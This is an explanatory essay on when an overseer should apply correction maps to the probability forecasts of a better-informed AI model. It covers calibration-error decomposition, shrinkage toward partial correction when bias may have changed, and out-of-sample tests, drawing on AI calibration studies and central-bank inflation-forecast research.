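# When an overseer should recalibrate the predictions of a better-informed AI model

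## What recalibration is and what the overseer can know

Recalibration means changing a forecast by a rule fitted to past forecasts and their outcomes. Weather services, economists and machine-learning engineers all do it. It poses a particular difficulty when the person correcting the forecast knows less about each case than the forecaster, as is usually true of someone who receives predictions from a capable AI model.

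Suppose a purchasing manager's company uses a model to predict whether deliveries will arrive on time. Over the past year the model gave 200 deliveries an 80% chance of arriving on time, and 130 of them (65%) did. Today it gives another delivery 80%. The model has processed the contracts, the supplier's messages and the shipping data. The manager has read none of this and has no view of her own about the delivery, but she has the model's record. She must decide whether to read 80% as 65%.

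The model here is the *forecaster*, which is whoever issues the prediction and can also be a group of people, such as the staff of a central bank. The manager is the *overseer*, who receives the prediction, knows less about the case and may correct the prediction before use. The 80% is the *raw forecast*, and the rule that turns it into 65% is a *correction map*. A full map has an entry for every probability the model might give. The simplest map replaces each stated probability with how often the event happened in past cases where the forecaster gave that probability. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2023), a paper in economic theory, gives the example of a forecaster who predicts a 70% chance of rain on days that turn out rainy 40% of the time. The map changes every 70% to 40%. The paper adds that this correction is certain to help only in retrospect, because nobody knows the frequency until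 the days are over, and it may change.

Current models' predictions can be off by far more than 15 percentage points. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling, state a probability for each, and then try to settle them. After the researchers removed problems that were already solved or badly posed, 87 remained. The average stated probability was 61.7%, but the model settled only nine problems, or 10.3%. It settled three of the eight to which it had given a probability between 80% and 89%. An overseer with no training in geometry could not have judged any of these problems, but could have learned from the record that the stated probabilities were much too high. It is less clear how much too high they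 were, because three successes in eight are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 14% to 69%, and some of the solved problems shared an argument, so the record provides less evidence than the number of problems suggests.

An overseer may have little basis for correcting the model's judgement on more ordinary questions, too. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters from Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). If professionals who study each question have no clear advantage over the bots, a busy overseer is unlikely to have one.

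### Scoring forecasts

*Calibration error* is the gap between stated probabilities and the frequencies with which the events then happen. To get a single number, analysts usually sort forecasts into bands, take the gap in each band between the average forecast and the observed frequency, and average the gaps, weighting each band by its share of the forecasts:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |average forecast in band b − frequency in band b|

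Expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.513 in the conjecture study, almost equal to the gap between the model's average confidence (61.7%) and its accuracy (10.3%), because the model was overconfident in every band. ECE uses absolute values, so it doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, which an overseer needs to know. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports average confidence minus accuracy, which is positive for an overconfident model.

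Two other scores judge each forecast against its own outcome. The *Brier score* is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. *Log loss* is the average of −log(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened. Lower is better for both. Here are six of the manager's deliveries, scored by hand with natural logarithms:

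| Delivery | Raw forecast | Outcome | Squared gap | Log loss | Squared gap if 80% becomes 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | on time (1) | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.1225 |
| B | 80% | on time (1) | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.1225 |
| C | 80% | late (0) | 0.64 | 1.61 | 0.4225 |
| D | 30% | late (0) | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| E | 30% | on time (1) | 0.49 | 1.20 | 0.49 |
| F | 30% | late (0) | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
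| **Average** | | | **0.232** | **0.66** | **0.223** |

Two of the three 80% deliveries arrived on time, a gap of 13 points, and one of the three 30% deliveries did, a gap of 3 points, so the ECE is about 0.08. Reading 80% as 65% worsens the scores for A and B and improves the score for C by slightly more than the two losses together. Lowering a probability always worsens the score when the event happens, so the overseer is relying on a better average across the class of cases and will get worse scores on many of them. Over all 200 deliveries at 80%, the correction would have cut the manager's Brier score from 0.25, which she would have got by writing 50% every time, to 0.2275.

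Brier score and log loss differ in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. If a forecaster gives 90% to an event that doesn't happen, the penalty is 0.81 on the Brier score and 2.3 in log loss. At 99% the penalties are 0.98 and 4.6, and at 100% they are 1 and infinity. Studies also calculate the Brier score differently. *LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) scores football forecasts over three outcomes (home win, draw, away win) and adds up the squared gaps, so its Brier score runs from 0 to 2 and a forecaster who gives each outcome a third scores 0.667. These scores are not directly comparable with Brier scores for yes-or-no events.

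When a forecast is a quantity rather than a probability, average error (outcome minus forecast) corresponds to calibration error, and average squared error corresponds to the Brier score. Suppose a forecaster predicts inflation of 2.0, 3.0, 2.5 and 4.0 per cent over four years, and the outcomes are 2.6, 3.2, 3.3 and 4.4. The errors are 0.6, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.4, which average 0.5, and their squares average 0.30. Adding half a point to each forecast would have changed the errors to 0.1, −0.3, 0.3 and −0.1 and reduced the average square to 0.05. An overseer who adds half a point to the fifth forecast is assuming that the forecaster will keep predicting too low.

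### Calibration is not informativeness

Foster and Hart use two rain forecasters to show that calibration alone proves little. In their example, it rains on every odd day and never on an even one. The first forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain on odd days and 0% on even days, while the second gives 50% every day. Both are calibrated, because it rains on all of the 100% days, none of the 0% days and half of the 50% days. But only the first forecaster helps someone decide whether to carry an umbrella. The first has a Brier score of 0, and the second has a score of 0.25.

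A forecaster who gives 75% on odd days and 25% on even days is badly calibrated, since it always rains on the 75% days and never on the 25% days, yet has a Brier score of 0.0625, far better than the calibrated forecaster who always gives 50%. An overseer with a record could repair these forecasts completely by reading 75% as 100% and 25% as 0%. No correction map can do anything for the forecaster who always gives 50%, because the overseer has no way to tell one 50% from another. (The next section splits the Brier score into these two parts, the one that relabelling can remove and the one that it cannot.)

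Calibration is also easy to achieve. Foster and Hart note that some procedures guarantee calibrated forecasts in the long run, whatever the weather does, without any knowledge of meteorology. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), a study of language models on prediction-market questions, cautions that a low ECE does not necessarily mean a small forecasting loss. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) ranked 15 frontier models by the Brier score of their stated confidence, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

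In the conjecture study, the raw forecasts scored 0.351, worse than a flat forecast of 50% would have. A flat 10% would have scored about 0.093, though nobody knew that rate beforehand. But a flat forecast would have lost the useful information in how the model ranked the problems. About 71% of the time, the model had given a higher probability to a problem it went on to solve than to one it failed to solve, and the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more included four of the nine successes. A mathematician choosing which problems to give the model would want to keep that ranking while distrusting the probabilities themselves.

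### Two kinds of private information

*Private information* is what the forecaster knows and the overseer does not. Some of it concerns the case, such as the contracts, the supplier's messages and the ship's position. *Forecasting with Feedback* (Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu, 2023) models this kind of information as a signal about the state of the economy that the forecaster observes and the policymaker does not. The policymaker has only the forecast, just as the purchasing manager has only one number to represent everything the model has extracted about a delivery. If she reads 80% as 65% and 60% as 50%, she still ranks the first delivery as the safer one. A correction therefore preserves information about the case fairly well, provided it maps different forecasts to different numbers.

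The forecaster may also know how its own errors, or the world, have changed since the record was made. Suppose the developer retrained the model last month and its 80% forecasts now come true 80% of the time, but the manager's record doesn't yet show this. If she keeps reading 80% as 65%, her Brier score on these deliveries is 0.1825 when it could have been 0.16. The loss of 0.0225 equals what the same correction gained her on the old deliveries. What the forecaster knows about such changes is the private information that a correction usually overrides, because applying a map fitted to the past assumes that nothing has changed.

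Changes of this sort are common in economic forecasting. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu averaged the errors of the US Federal Reserve staff's year-ahead inflation forecasts, known as the Greenbook forecasts, over rolling ten-year windows ending between 1980 and 2019. The bias kept the same sign for long stretches, which would have encouraged an outsider to correct it, and then reversed. An overseer who added the past decade's average error to each new forecast would have adjusted it in the wrong direction after each reversal, until the ten-year average also changed sign. *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?* (2025) reports that bias corrections generally improved the South Korean central bank's inflation forecasts before COVID-19, except at three quarters ahead. After the outbreak, most corrections did not improve on the raw forecasts, apart from some for the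 current quarter. An overseer could have suspended the correction when the pandemic struck, but a change inside an AI model may come without any visible warning.

Michael and colleagues' results show how much calibration can change from one model to another. In one of their tests, a model predicts the age at which a person will die, given the person's sex and present age, and gives the probability that its prediction is within a certain number of years of the actual age. Actuarial tables supply the real probability. Claude Haiku 3 gave 79.8% on average when the real figure was 53.0%. Claude Sonnet 4, a later model from the same developer, gave 49.8% when the real figure was 54.0%. An overseer who had learned to subtract 27 points from the older model's confidence, and kept doing so, would have read the newer model's answers as about 23% likely to be right.

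An overseer who adjusts a model's confidence using only its past record risks making the predictions less accurate whenever that record is out of date. Some people think this risk is negligible. One participant in the discussion under *Tim Hua's shortform*, a thread about overconfident AI systems, called correcting for systematic overconfidence "basically free", since the confidence can simply be adjusted down. That remark was about an AI system adjusting its own confidence. The claim is more plausible in that case because the system can also draw on whatever it knows about recent changes.

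### Epistemic efficiency

In the limiting case, the overseer cannot improve the model's predictions. This is called epistemic efficiency, a term from *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, a page on Arbital, a wiki that hosted early writing about AI alignment. The page defines it relative to a person and a subject: "You cannot predict directional biases in the agent's estimates (within a domain)." An efficient forecaster can still be wrong by a wide margin. In the page's example, a superintelligence estimating the number of hydrogen atoms in a star will not get the exact number, but people should not expect to know in advance that its estimate will be 10% too high. Similarly, share prices in heavily traded markets are often wrong, but almost nobody can reliably say in which direction.

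Arbital expects this of a very capable system because the system could use any reasoning by which people could foresee the overestimate, so it would already have made the adjustment. A comment on the page turns this into a short proof: an AI will not knowingly remain biased, and a superintelligence predicts its own remaining errors better than people do, so people cannot predict an error that it has left in place. The argument is good for errors that people could find by reasoning, but weaker for errors that take data to find. However well a model reasons, it cannot tally its forecasts if it never learns how they turned out, and a model that could have checked itself on some class of questions may never have done so. The model may lack the manager's record of 200 deliveries, in which case it can be efficient relative to a manager who has kept no record but inefficient relative to this one.

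In forecasting theory, a forecaster who wants the smallest expected squared error, and whose forecast does not affect the outcome, should report the outcome's expected value given everything the forecaster knows. The errors then average zero and are uncorrelated with that knowledge, since the forecaster could have used any correlation to improve the forecast. The Alignment Research Center's *Research update* proposes a similar requirement for heuristic estimators, which are procedures for estimating mathematical quantities from arguments about them. This requirement, called the principle of unpredictable errors, is that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. A forecaster can meet either standard and still make errors that an overseer with other data could predict.

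A forecaster may also have good reason to accept predictable bias. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu consider a policymaker who acts on a forecast and so changes the outcome by an amount the forecaster cannot be sure of. They show that a forecast that responds fully to the forecaster's information then makes the outcome more volatile. The forecaster can reduce the total squared error by making the forecast respond less, at the cost of some bias. They offer this as one possible explanation among others for the Greenbook's record. This reason for bias does not arise when the forecast has no influence on the event, as with the weather.

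Whether a model is efficient relative to an overseer has to be tested, and the answer varies by domain. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra was far from efficient in research mathematics. Schröder and colleagues averaged the probabilities that seven models from different developers gave for the 2026 football World Cup and found no consistent bias. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, forecasting two hours before kick-off with web access, scored 0.497, and the bookmakers' closing odds scored 0.498. The tournament had only 104 matches, so Schröder and colleagues could have missed a modest bias, but an overseer would have had no good reason to correct those forecasts in either direction.

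How well a model is calibrated depends on difficulty, even within one kind of task. In Michael and colleagues' tests, 11 models from 2024 and 2025 stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time, but they were overconfident on hard material and underconfident on much of the easy material. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) compares stated confidence with accuracy on a standard and a hard set of tasks. The GPT model was overconfident by 11 points on the standard tasks and 37 points on the hard ones. The Claude model was underconfident by 2.5 points on the standard tasks and overconfident by about 20 on the hard ones, so a correction learned from the hard tasks would have made it even more underconfident on the standard ones.

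## What a correction can gain and what it can lose

An overseer who has only the raw forecast must treat every 80% forecast the same way. This limits how much a correction can gain, and a little algebra gives the exact limit.

### Splitting the error in two

Take all the cases in which the forecaster stated the probability x, and let m be the frequency with which the event happens in such cases. If y is the outcome of one case (1 or 0), the gap between forecast and outcome is x − y = (x − m) + (m − y). Squaring this and averaging over the cases gives

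average of (x − y)² = (x − m)² + average of (m − y)²

The cross term, 2(x − m)(m − y), averages zero because m is the average of y. The last term equals m(1 − m), since every outcome is 1 or 0. For the purchasing manager's 200 deliveries at 80%, of which 65% arrived on time, the split is 0.25 = 0.0225 + 0.2275. Averaging over all the forecasts, with each weighted by how often it occurs, gives

Brier score = average of (x − m)² + average of m(1 − m)

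The first part is calibration error in squared form. Foster and Hart call the second part the refinement score and show that it is the lowest Brier score that relabelling the forecasts can achieve. Within a group of cases that share a forecast, the single number with the smallest average squared distance from the outcomes is their average, m. The best map therefore replaces x with m, which removes the first part and leaves the second unchanged. The manager can gain at most 0.0225 on her 80% deliveries by correcting the forecasts. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) shows that for log loss and similar scores, too, calibration error equals the raw loss minus the lowest loss that any map of the forecast could achieve.

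For quantities, the average squared error splits into the square of the average error and the variance of the errors. In the earlier inflation example, 0.30 = 0.5² + 0.05, and adding half a point to each forecast removed the 0.25. The same identity shows how much of the error in the conjecture study was removable. The model's stated probabilities were 51.4 points too high on average, so with hindsight, subtracting 51.4 points from each would have cut the Brier score by 0.514², or 0.264, from 0.351 to about 0.087. (Any forecast that fell below zero would become 0%.)

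The error left after the best correction comes partly from chance and partly from information missing from the forecast. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, give an example in which half the cases have a 90% chance of the event and half have a 10% chance. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 and one who says 90% and 10% scores 0.09, and no correction map can recover the difference of 0.16. When they corrected forecasts on simulated data, the calibration part of the error fell almost to zero, but the loss from missing information stayed essentially the same. Giving the forecasting model a second variable reduced that loss. *Calibrating sufficiently*, a 2021 paper on the same decomposition, repeats the advice to train a new model when missing information is the problem.

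The overseer usually cannot tell from her record how much of the 0.2275 is due to chance. Her record would look the same whether every delivery predicted at 80% really had a 65% chance of arriving on time, or half had a 90% chance and half had a 40% chance.

The two parts of the error can also change separately. Berta and colleagues tracked both while training an image classifier and found that they were lowest at different times. A new version of a model can therefore be better informed than the old one but worse calibrated.

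### From hindsight to a fitted map

In the algebra above, m is the true frequency, but the overseer has only an estimate of it from a limited number of cases, and a map based on that estimate can do worse than no map. Suppose the model predicted an event at 90% in 12 past cases, and it happened every time. A map that copies this record changes the next 90% to 100%, and a single failure then makes the log loss infinite. Berta and colleagues warn that choosing freely among all possible maps on a finite sample would lead to "drastic overfitting".

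Charpentier and Fernandes Machado found harm of this kind on a standard set of German credit records. They fitted a correction map for each of four forecasting models on one part of the data and scored it on another. Correction cut the log loss of a logistic regression from 0.73 to 0.55, but raised it from 0.52 to 0.63, 0.75 and 0.63 for the other three models. The Brier scores changed by about 0.01 or less. They attribute the harm to distortions in the maps, which had step-like stretches for the tree-based models.

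A wide range of corrections can pass even a fairly strict calibration test. In *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions*, Guthrie and Franck (2024) spread out forecasts of home wins in ice hockey as far as they could while keeping a required probability that the forecasts were calibrated. When they required a 99% probability of calibration, the corrected forecasts ran from 26% to 78%. At 95%, they ran from 10% to 91%.

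With enough data, the gap between the fitted map and the hindsight map closes. Foster and Hart prove this for a rule that recomputes the simplest map, the table of past frequencies, before each new forecast. Whatever the outcomes are, the rule's Brier score exceeds the refinement score by at most N(ln t + 1)/t, where N is the number of different forecasts in use and t is the number of cases so far. If a forecaster uses eleven round numbers from 0% to 100%, the bound is 0.011 after 10,000 cases. After 200 cases it is 0.35, which is more than the whole Brier score of someone who always says 50%, so it offers the manager no protection. The bound also compares the rule with the best single map for the entire period, and if the forecaster changed halfway through, even that map may gain little.

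### Maps that merge cases

Suppose the manager has 600 past deliveries, 200 at each of three forecasts. Of those at 95%, 90% arrived on time, compared with 65% of those at 80% and 50% of those at 60%. The table compares the raw forecasts with three maps. The last column is the AUC (area under the ROC curve), a common measure of ranking. It is the chance that an on-time delivery had a higher forecast than a late one, counting ties as half.

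| Map | Reads 95%, 80%, 60% as | Calibration part | Remainder | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95%, 80%, 60% | 0.012 | 0.189 | 0.201 | 0.705 |
| Strictly increasing | 90%, 65%, 50% | 0 | 0.189 | 0.189 | 0.705 |
| Flat at the bottom | 90%, 57.5%, 57.5% | 0 | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.667 |
| Constant | 68.3% for all | 0 | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.5 |

All three maps produce perfectly calibrated forecasts, but only the strictly increasing one keeps all the information in the raw forecasts. It gives each raw forecast a different corrected value, so anyone who has the map can recover the original 80% from the corrected 65%. The flat map still improves on the raw forecasts, but it loses about a third of the possible gain because the manager can no longer distinguish a delivery at 80% from one at 60%. The constant map discards all the information in the raw forecasts and scores worse than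 no correction.

The spread of calibrated forecasts measures the information in them. *Partial Information Framework* (Satopää, Jensen and colleagues, 2015) proves that a calibrated forecaster's predictions vary at least as much as those of a calibrated forecaster with less information. In the table, the remainder is 0.216 (the score of the constant) minus the variance of the corrected forecasts. That variance is 0.027 for the strictly increasing map and 0.023 for the flat one. Spread doesn't measure information before calibration, because an overconfident forecaster's raw predictions can be widely spread and contain very little information.

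Flat stretches are common in practice. Isotonic regression, a popular way of fitting a map, requires only that a higher raw forecast never receives a lower corrected one, so it can create ties, as *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) notes. The fitted map is a staircase, and all cases on one step receive the same estimate, as *Isotonic Recalibration under a Low Signal-to-Noise Ratio* (2023) describes. Rounding can also create ties. An overseer who rounds corrected forecasts to the nearest ten points reports both 65% and 70% as 70%.

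Merging two groups that really have the same frequency does no damage, since Foster and Hart show that it leaves the refinement score unchanged. If the frequencies differ and the groups are of equal size, merging worsens the score, averaged over the cases in both, by a quarter of the squared difference. With frequencies of 65% and 50% that is 0.0056, and with 65% and 63% it is 0.0001. When the record is short, an overseer may reasonably accept a small loss to get an estimate based on twice as many cases. She can also keep the raw forecast next to the corrected one, so that anyone who later uses the prediction still has the forecaster's distinctions.

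### What an unchanged ranking protects

A strictly increasing map g leaves every ranking as it was, and the proof takes two lines:

1. For any two raw forecasts x₁ and x₂, g(x₁) > g(x₂) exactly when x₁ > x₂, and g(x₁) = g(x₂) exactly when x₁ = x₂.
2. Any measure that depends only on which of two forecasts is higher, or whether they tie, therefore has the same value before and after the correction.

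The AUC and rank correlations depend only on the order of the predictions. In the conjecture study, no strictly increasing correction could have changed the model's AUC of about 0.71 or which ten problems looked most promising. If the overseer needs only the ranking, she has no reason to correct the predictions. If the ranking is poor, such a correction will not improve it. Darmon, Sinha and colleagues (2026) recommend replacing or retraining the model in that case, as part of *proxymate*, a framework that Meta uses to check stand-in measurements.

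The proof assumes one map for all cases. Suppose the manager instead uses separate maps for domestic and overseas suppliers, and corrects a domestic 80% to 65% but an overseas 75% to 72%. She now overrules the model by rating the overseas delivery as safer than the domestic one. That may be an improvement if the two kinds of delivery really do differ in this way.

A correction can change decisions even when it leaves the ranking unchanged. If the manager orders backup stock whenever the chance of punctual delivery is below 70%, and she reads the model's 80% as 65%, she orders backup for every delivery that the model puts at 80%. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado prove that any cut-off applied to the corrected forecasts matches some cut-off applied to the raw ones, so for a single yes-or-no decision, correcting the forecast amounts to moving the cut-off. With the strictly increasing map in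 the table, ordering backup below a corrected 70% is the same as ordering it whenever the raw forecast is 80% or less. If the model has since improved and its 80% is now accurate, the correction leads the manager to buy stock she doesn't need.

### Correcting a bias that has changed

The model and numbers here are invented for illustration. In n past cases, a forecaster's errors (outcome minus forecast) were independent, with a long-run average of b and a variance of s². In the next case, the expected error is rb, where r is the share of the old bias that persists. The bias is unchanged if r is 1, gone if r is 0, and reversed if r is negative. The variance stays the same, the new error is independent of the old ones, and the correction does not influence the outcome. The overseer averages the n past errors and adds a fraction k of that average to the new forecast.

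The variance s² in the new case is beyond anyone's control, so the quantity to compare is the excess error, meaning the expected squared error above s². With no correction, the excess is r²b². With a fraction k, the correction leaves a bias of (r − k)b and brings in sampling noise from the estimate, whose variance is s²/n:

excess error = (r − k)²b² + k²s²/n

Full correction (k = 1) gives (1 − r)²b² + s²/n. Subtracting this from r²b² shows that full correction helps only if

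(2r − 1)b² > s²/n

Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives the best fraction:

k = r·b² / (b² + s²/n)

*Shrinkage* means applying only a fraction of the estimated correction. The table shows the case of b = 0.5, s = 1 and n = 20.

| Share of bias that persists (r) | Excess error, no correction | Excess error, full correction | Best fraction | Excess error, best fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
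| 1 | 0.2500 | 0.0500 | 0.83 | 0.0417 |
| 0.75 | 0.1406 | 0.0656 | 0.63 | 0.0234 |
| 0.6 | 0.0900 | 0.0900 | 0.50 | 0.0150 |
| 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.1125 | 0.42 | 0.0104 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.3000 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.2500 | 1.0500 | −0.83 | 0.0417 |

If the bias persists in full, correcting it cuts the excess error from 0.25 to 0.05. If half of it persists, full correction nearly doubles the excess error, while correcting by the best fraction removes five-sixths of the error that would remain without correction. At r = 0, the forecaster has already removed the bias, so the overseer corrects it a second time. For example, if a forecaster's inflation predictions used to be half a point too low and it has started adding half a point to them, an overseer who adds another half point makes them half a point too high. The excess error is then b² plus the sampling noise. The last row describes what an outsider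 would have faced after one of the reversals in the Greenbook forecasts if the bias had kept its size and changed its sign.

Adding a constant to every forecast preserves their order perfectly, so none of this harm shows up in a measure of ranking.

The noise term is a familiar problem in economic forecasting. *postshock* (2026), a paper on forecasting after sudden shocks, cites a 1996 finding by Clements and Hendry that "intercept corrections", which add a recent error to new forecasts, can reduce bias but may make the errors more variable. If the overseer uses only the latest error (n = 1), full correction with the values above raises the excess error from 0.25 to 1, even when the bias persists completely. Averaging over more errors reduces the noise, and the simplest correction in *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?* adds the mean of a fixed number of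 recent errors.

When the model has no bias, full correction only adds s²/n to the expected squared error. Darmon and colleagues report a proof of a similar result for estimates of an overall average. The usual adjustment adds the model's mean error on a small checked sample to its estimate. If the estimate was already adequate, this always increases the expected squared error.

More data cannot make up for a low r. With b = 0.5 and s = 1, full correction starts to help after 4 past cases if all of the bias persists, after 8 if three-quarters persists and after 20 if 60% does. If half or less persists, it never helps, however many past cases there are. The manager's 15-point correction gains 0.0225 if nothing has changed, minus sampling noise of only about 0.0011 with 200 deliveries (0.65 × 0.35 / 200). Reading 80% as 65% therefore helps her if slightly more than half of the 15-point gap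 persists, which means that fewer than about 72% of the deliveries the model rates at 80% now arrive on time. A thousand more old deliveries would hardly change that threshold.

### Estimating how much of the bias persists

The overseer can estimate b and s² from the record, but the square of the average past error overstates b² by s²/n on average. If she measures an average error of 0.5 over 20 cases with s = 1, a better estimate of b² is 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20, and the best fraction is 0.8r. She can't estimate r from the record alone, because it describes the next forecast, whose outcome she doesn't yet have. Most recalibration methods implicitly set r to 1. *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (Graziani, Rosner and colleagues, 2019) explicitly states the assumption that current forecasts have the same miscalibration as those in the archive.

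Fortunately, she needs only an average guess. The expected gain from applying a fraction k, compared with leaving the forecast alone, is

gain = 2k·r·b² − k²(b² + s²/n)

This is linear in r, so only her expected value of r matters. If she thinks the bias is equally likely to have persisted in full or to have gone, she should act as if r were 0.5, which in the example above means applying 42% of the correction. She then gains 0.156 if the bias has persisted and loses 0.052 if it has gone. Full correction would gain 0.20 in the first case and lose 0.30 in the second. The formula also shows that any positive fraction less than twice the best one beats no correction, so she can be fairly wrong about r and still do better than not correcting, as long as she errs towards correcting less.

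The overseer can get some evidence about r by dividing her record into successive stretches and comparing the average error in each with that in the next. For the Greenbook forecasts, an average r would have been too low in most years and much too high at the reversals. For AI models, the obvious comparison is between errors before and after a change of version. In the lifespan test by Michael and colleagues, the move from Claude Haiku 3 to Claude Sonnet 4 corresponds to an r of about −0.16. One pair can't support a general estimate, but it is enough to make r = 1 a poor default when a developer replaces a model.

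The age of the record also matters. Liu and Vasnev (2026), in *Corrected Forecast Combinations*, study a correction that adds a fraction of the latest error to the next forecast. It works when successive errors are similar. In surveys of US professional forecasters, a fraction of about one half did well, but the benefit largely disappeared when the latest available error was a few quarters old. An overseer who extends her record further back reduces sampling noise but may also reduce r.

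Liu and Vasnev also simulated what happens when errors become less persistent. They averaged two forecasts over 120 periods. In the first 60, 80% of one forecast's error and 60% of the other's carried over to the next period. After that, only 20% and 10% did. They tested two corrections to the average. One always added half of the latest error, and the other added a fraction estimated from all the data so far. Over all 120 periods, both corrections cut the average squared error by about a quarter, but in the last 60 they raised it by 11% and 21% respectively. The estimated fraction did more harm because it still reflected the earlier periods. At the end, an overseer who judged either correction by its whole history would have approved of it, even though it had made the forecasts worse over the last 60 periods.

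She can also ask why the bias arose and whether anyone has had a reason and an opportunity to remove it. A bias may persist after an update if it comes from the way a developer trains all its models, but it may already be gone if it came from a single unusual event, such as a pandemic. r is probably higher for a forecaster who never learns the outcomes than for one who receives the same record as the overseer. If the developer announces that it has retrained the model on exactly the outcomes in the manager's record, she should assume that r is close to zero until new deliveries show otherwise.

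## Testing whether past errors could have been corrected

An overseer can check how often past biases lasted long enough to be worth correcting, though she can't know how much of a bias will persist in the next forecast. She corrects each past forecast using only what she would have known when it was made, then checks whether the corrected forecasts were more accurate than the originals. Economists have run this test on decades of professional forecasts of inflation, growth and interest rates. Most corrections to the inflation and growth forecasts would have made them worse, while most corrections to the interest-rate forecasts would have improved them.

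### Measuring bias in a record

The overseer first has to decide which version of the outcome to score predictions against. Statistical agencies revise economic data for years and sometimes redefine them. Croushore (2026), in *Improving Biased Forecasts in Real Time*, gives the example of early 1996, when the US government changed its method of calculating real GDP, which changed the entire history of the series. Scoring a 1994 forecast against the new figures would mean blaming the forecaster for the change in definition. Croushore compared year-ahead forecasts of US inflation with six different releases of the data. For forecasts from 1971 to 2018, the average error ranged from −0.105 to +0.007 percentage points depending on the release, and was never statistically distinguishable from zero. Later releases draw on more information, but an overseer who waits for the last figures before a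 major redefinition may get no new evidence for five years. The purchasing manager has a similar but smaller choice, because a delivery could count as on time when the carrier logs it or when the warehouse unpacks it. She should score the model on whichever event she asked it to predict.

The simplest test for bias regresses the errors (outcome minus forecast) on a constant, which amounts to dividing the average error by its standard error. In the earlier inflation example, errors of 0.6, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.4 average 0.5 with a standard error of 0.13, so the average is 3.9 standard errors from zero. If the errors were independent, an unbiased forecaster would produce a result this extreme only about 3% of the time. But economic forecast errors are seldom independent. When someone predicts the coming year's inflation every quarter, successive forecasts share three quarters of their outcome period,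 so one surprise affects several errors, and the standard error has to allow for this.

A forecaster can pass this mean-bias test and still make predictable errors, because forecasts that are too high in some cases and too low in others can average out. The Mincer-Zarnowitz test, which two economists of those names proposed in 1969, looks for this by regressing outcomes on forecasts:

outcome = a + b × forecast + residual

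If no straight-line correction would help, the intercept a is 0 and the slope b is 1. A slope below 1 means that the forecasts are too spread out. The tests can disagree, as they did for the South Korean central bank's inflation forecasts for four quarters ahead. *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?* reports an average error of 0.13 points for these forecasts, which is no evidence of bias (p = 0.76). But the regression gave a = 1.56 and b = 0.42, and the test clearly rejected a = 0 and b = 1. According to the fitted line, an overseer should read a forecast of 3.5% as about 3.0% and a forecast of 1.5% as about 2.2%.

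The fitted line converts each forecast into a corrected one, and it keeps the forecasts in the same order as long as b is positive. This line, however, was fitted to only 26 forecasts. Croushore uses the mean-bias test instead because the Mincer-Zarnowitz test can be inaccurate in small samples, as Mankiw and Shapiro showed in 1986. An overseer with a short record of past forecasts should be wary of a correction supported only by a significant Mincer-Zarnowitz result.

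### Replaying history

Both tests use the whole record at once, but someone correcting a forecast in 1990 could not have known the errors of 2010. Eva and Winkler (2023), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation*, argue that the proper test is whether anyone could have predicted the errors at the time. They take the idea from finance. Stock returns look predictable in regressions on the full history, but Welch and Goyal found that most of this predictability disappeared when each prediction used only earlier data.

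An *out-of-sample test* of a correction works as follows:

1. Set aside the early part of the record as a training period.
2. At the first date after it, fit the correction to the errors already known by then, and apply it to the forecast issued on that date.
3. Move to the next date, add any newly published outcomes, refit the correction and apply it again.
4. At the end, add up the squared errors of the corrected and the raw forecasts since the training period, and express the difference as a share of the raw total.

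With the four inflation errors above and two years of training, the overseer adds 0.4 to the third forecast (the average of the first two errors, 0.6 and 0.2) and 0.53 to the fourth (the average of the first three). This shrinks the errors on those two forecasts from 0.8 and 0.4 to 0.4 and −0.13, and cuts their total squared error by 78%, from 0.80 to 0.18.

Eva and Winkler, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, applied this procedure to the average forecasts in two US surveys. They took 12 macroeconomic series from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which began in 1968. Blue Chip Financial Forecasts, from 1988, provided eight interest rates and three spreads (gaps between two rates). They tested forecasts made three quarters ahead, used a training period of 40 quarters, and treated the first published figure as the outcome.

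They tested several corrections. The mean-bias correction adds the average past error to the new forecast. The Mincer-Zarnowitz correction uses the fitted line. The revision correction adds a multiple of the forecasters' latest revision, on the theory that forecasters who raise a forecast tend not to raise it enough. Coibion and Gorodnichenko popularized this idea in 2015. The table gives the change in squared error for some of the series, so a positive number means the correction made the forecasts less accurate.

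| Series | Mean-bias correction | Mincer-Zarnowitz correction | Revision correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation (GDP deflator) | +41.6% | +47.6% | +2.3% |
| Inflation (consumer prices) | +7.3% | +4.3% | −1.5% |
| Real GDP growth | +4.0% | +15.3% | +11.9% |
| Unemployment rate | +2.9% | +4.1% | +25.1% |
| Housing starts | +4.3% | +10.0% | −4.7% |
| Federal funds rate | −6.1% | +0.7% | −20.3% |
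| 10-year Treasury yield | −29.5% | −5.4% | +0.1% |
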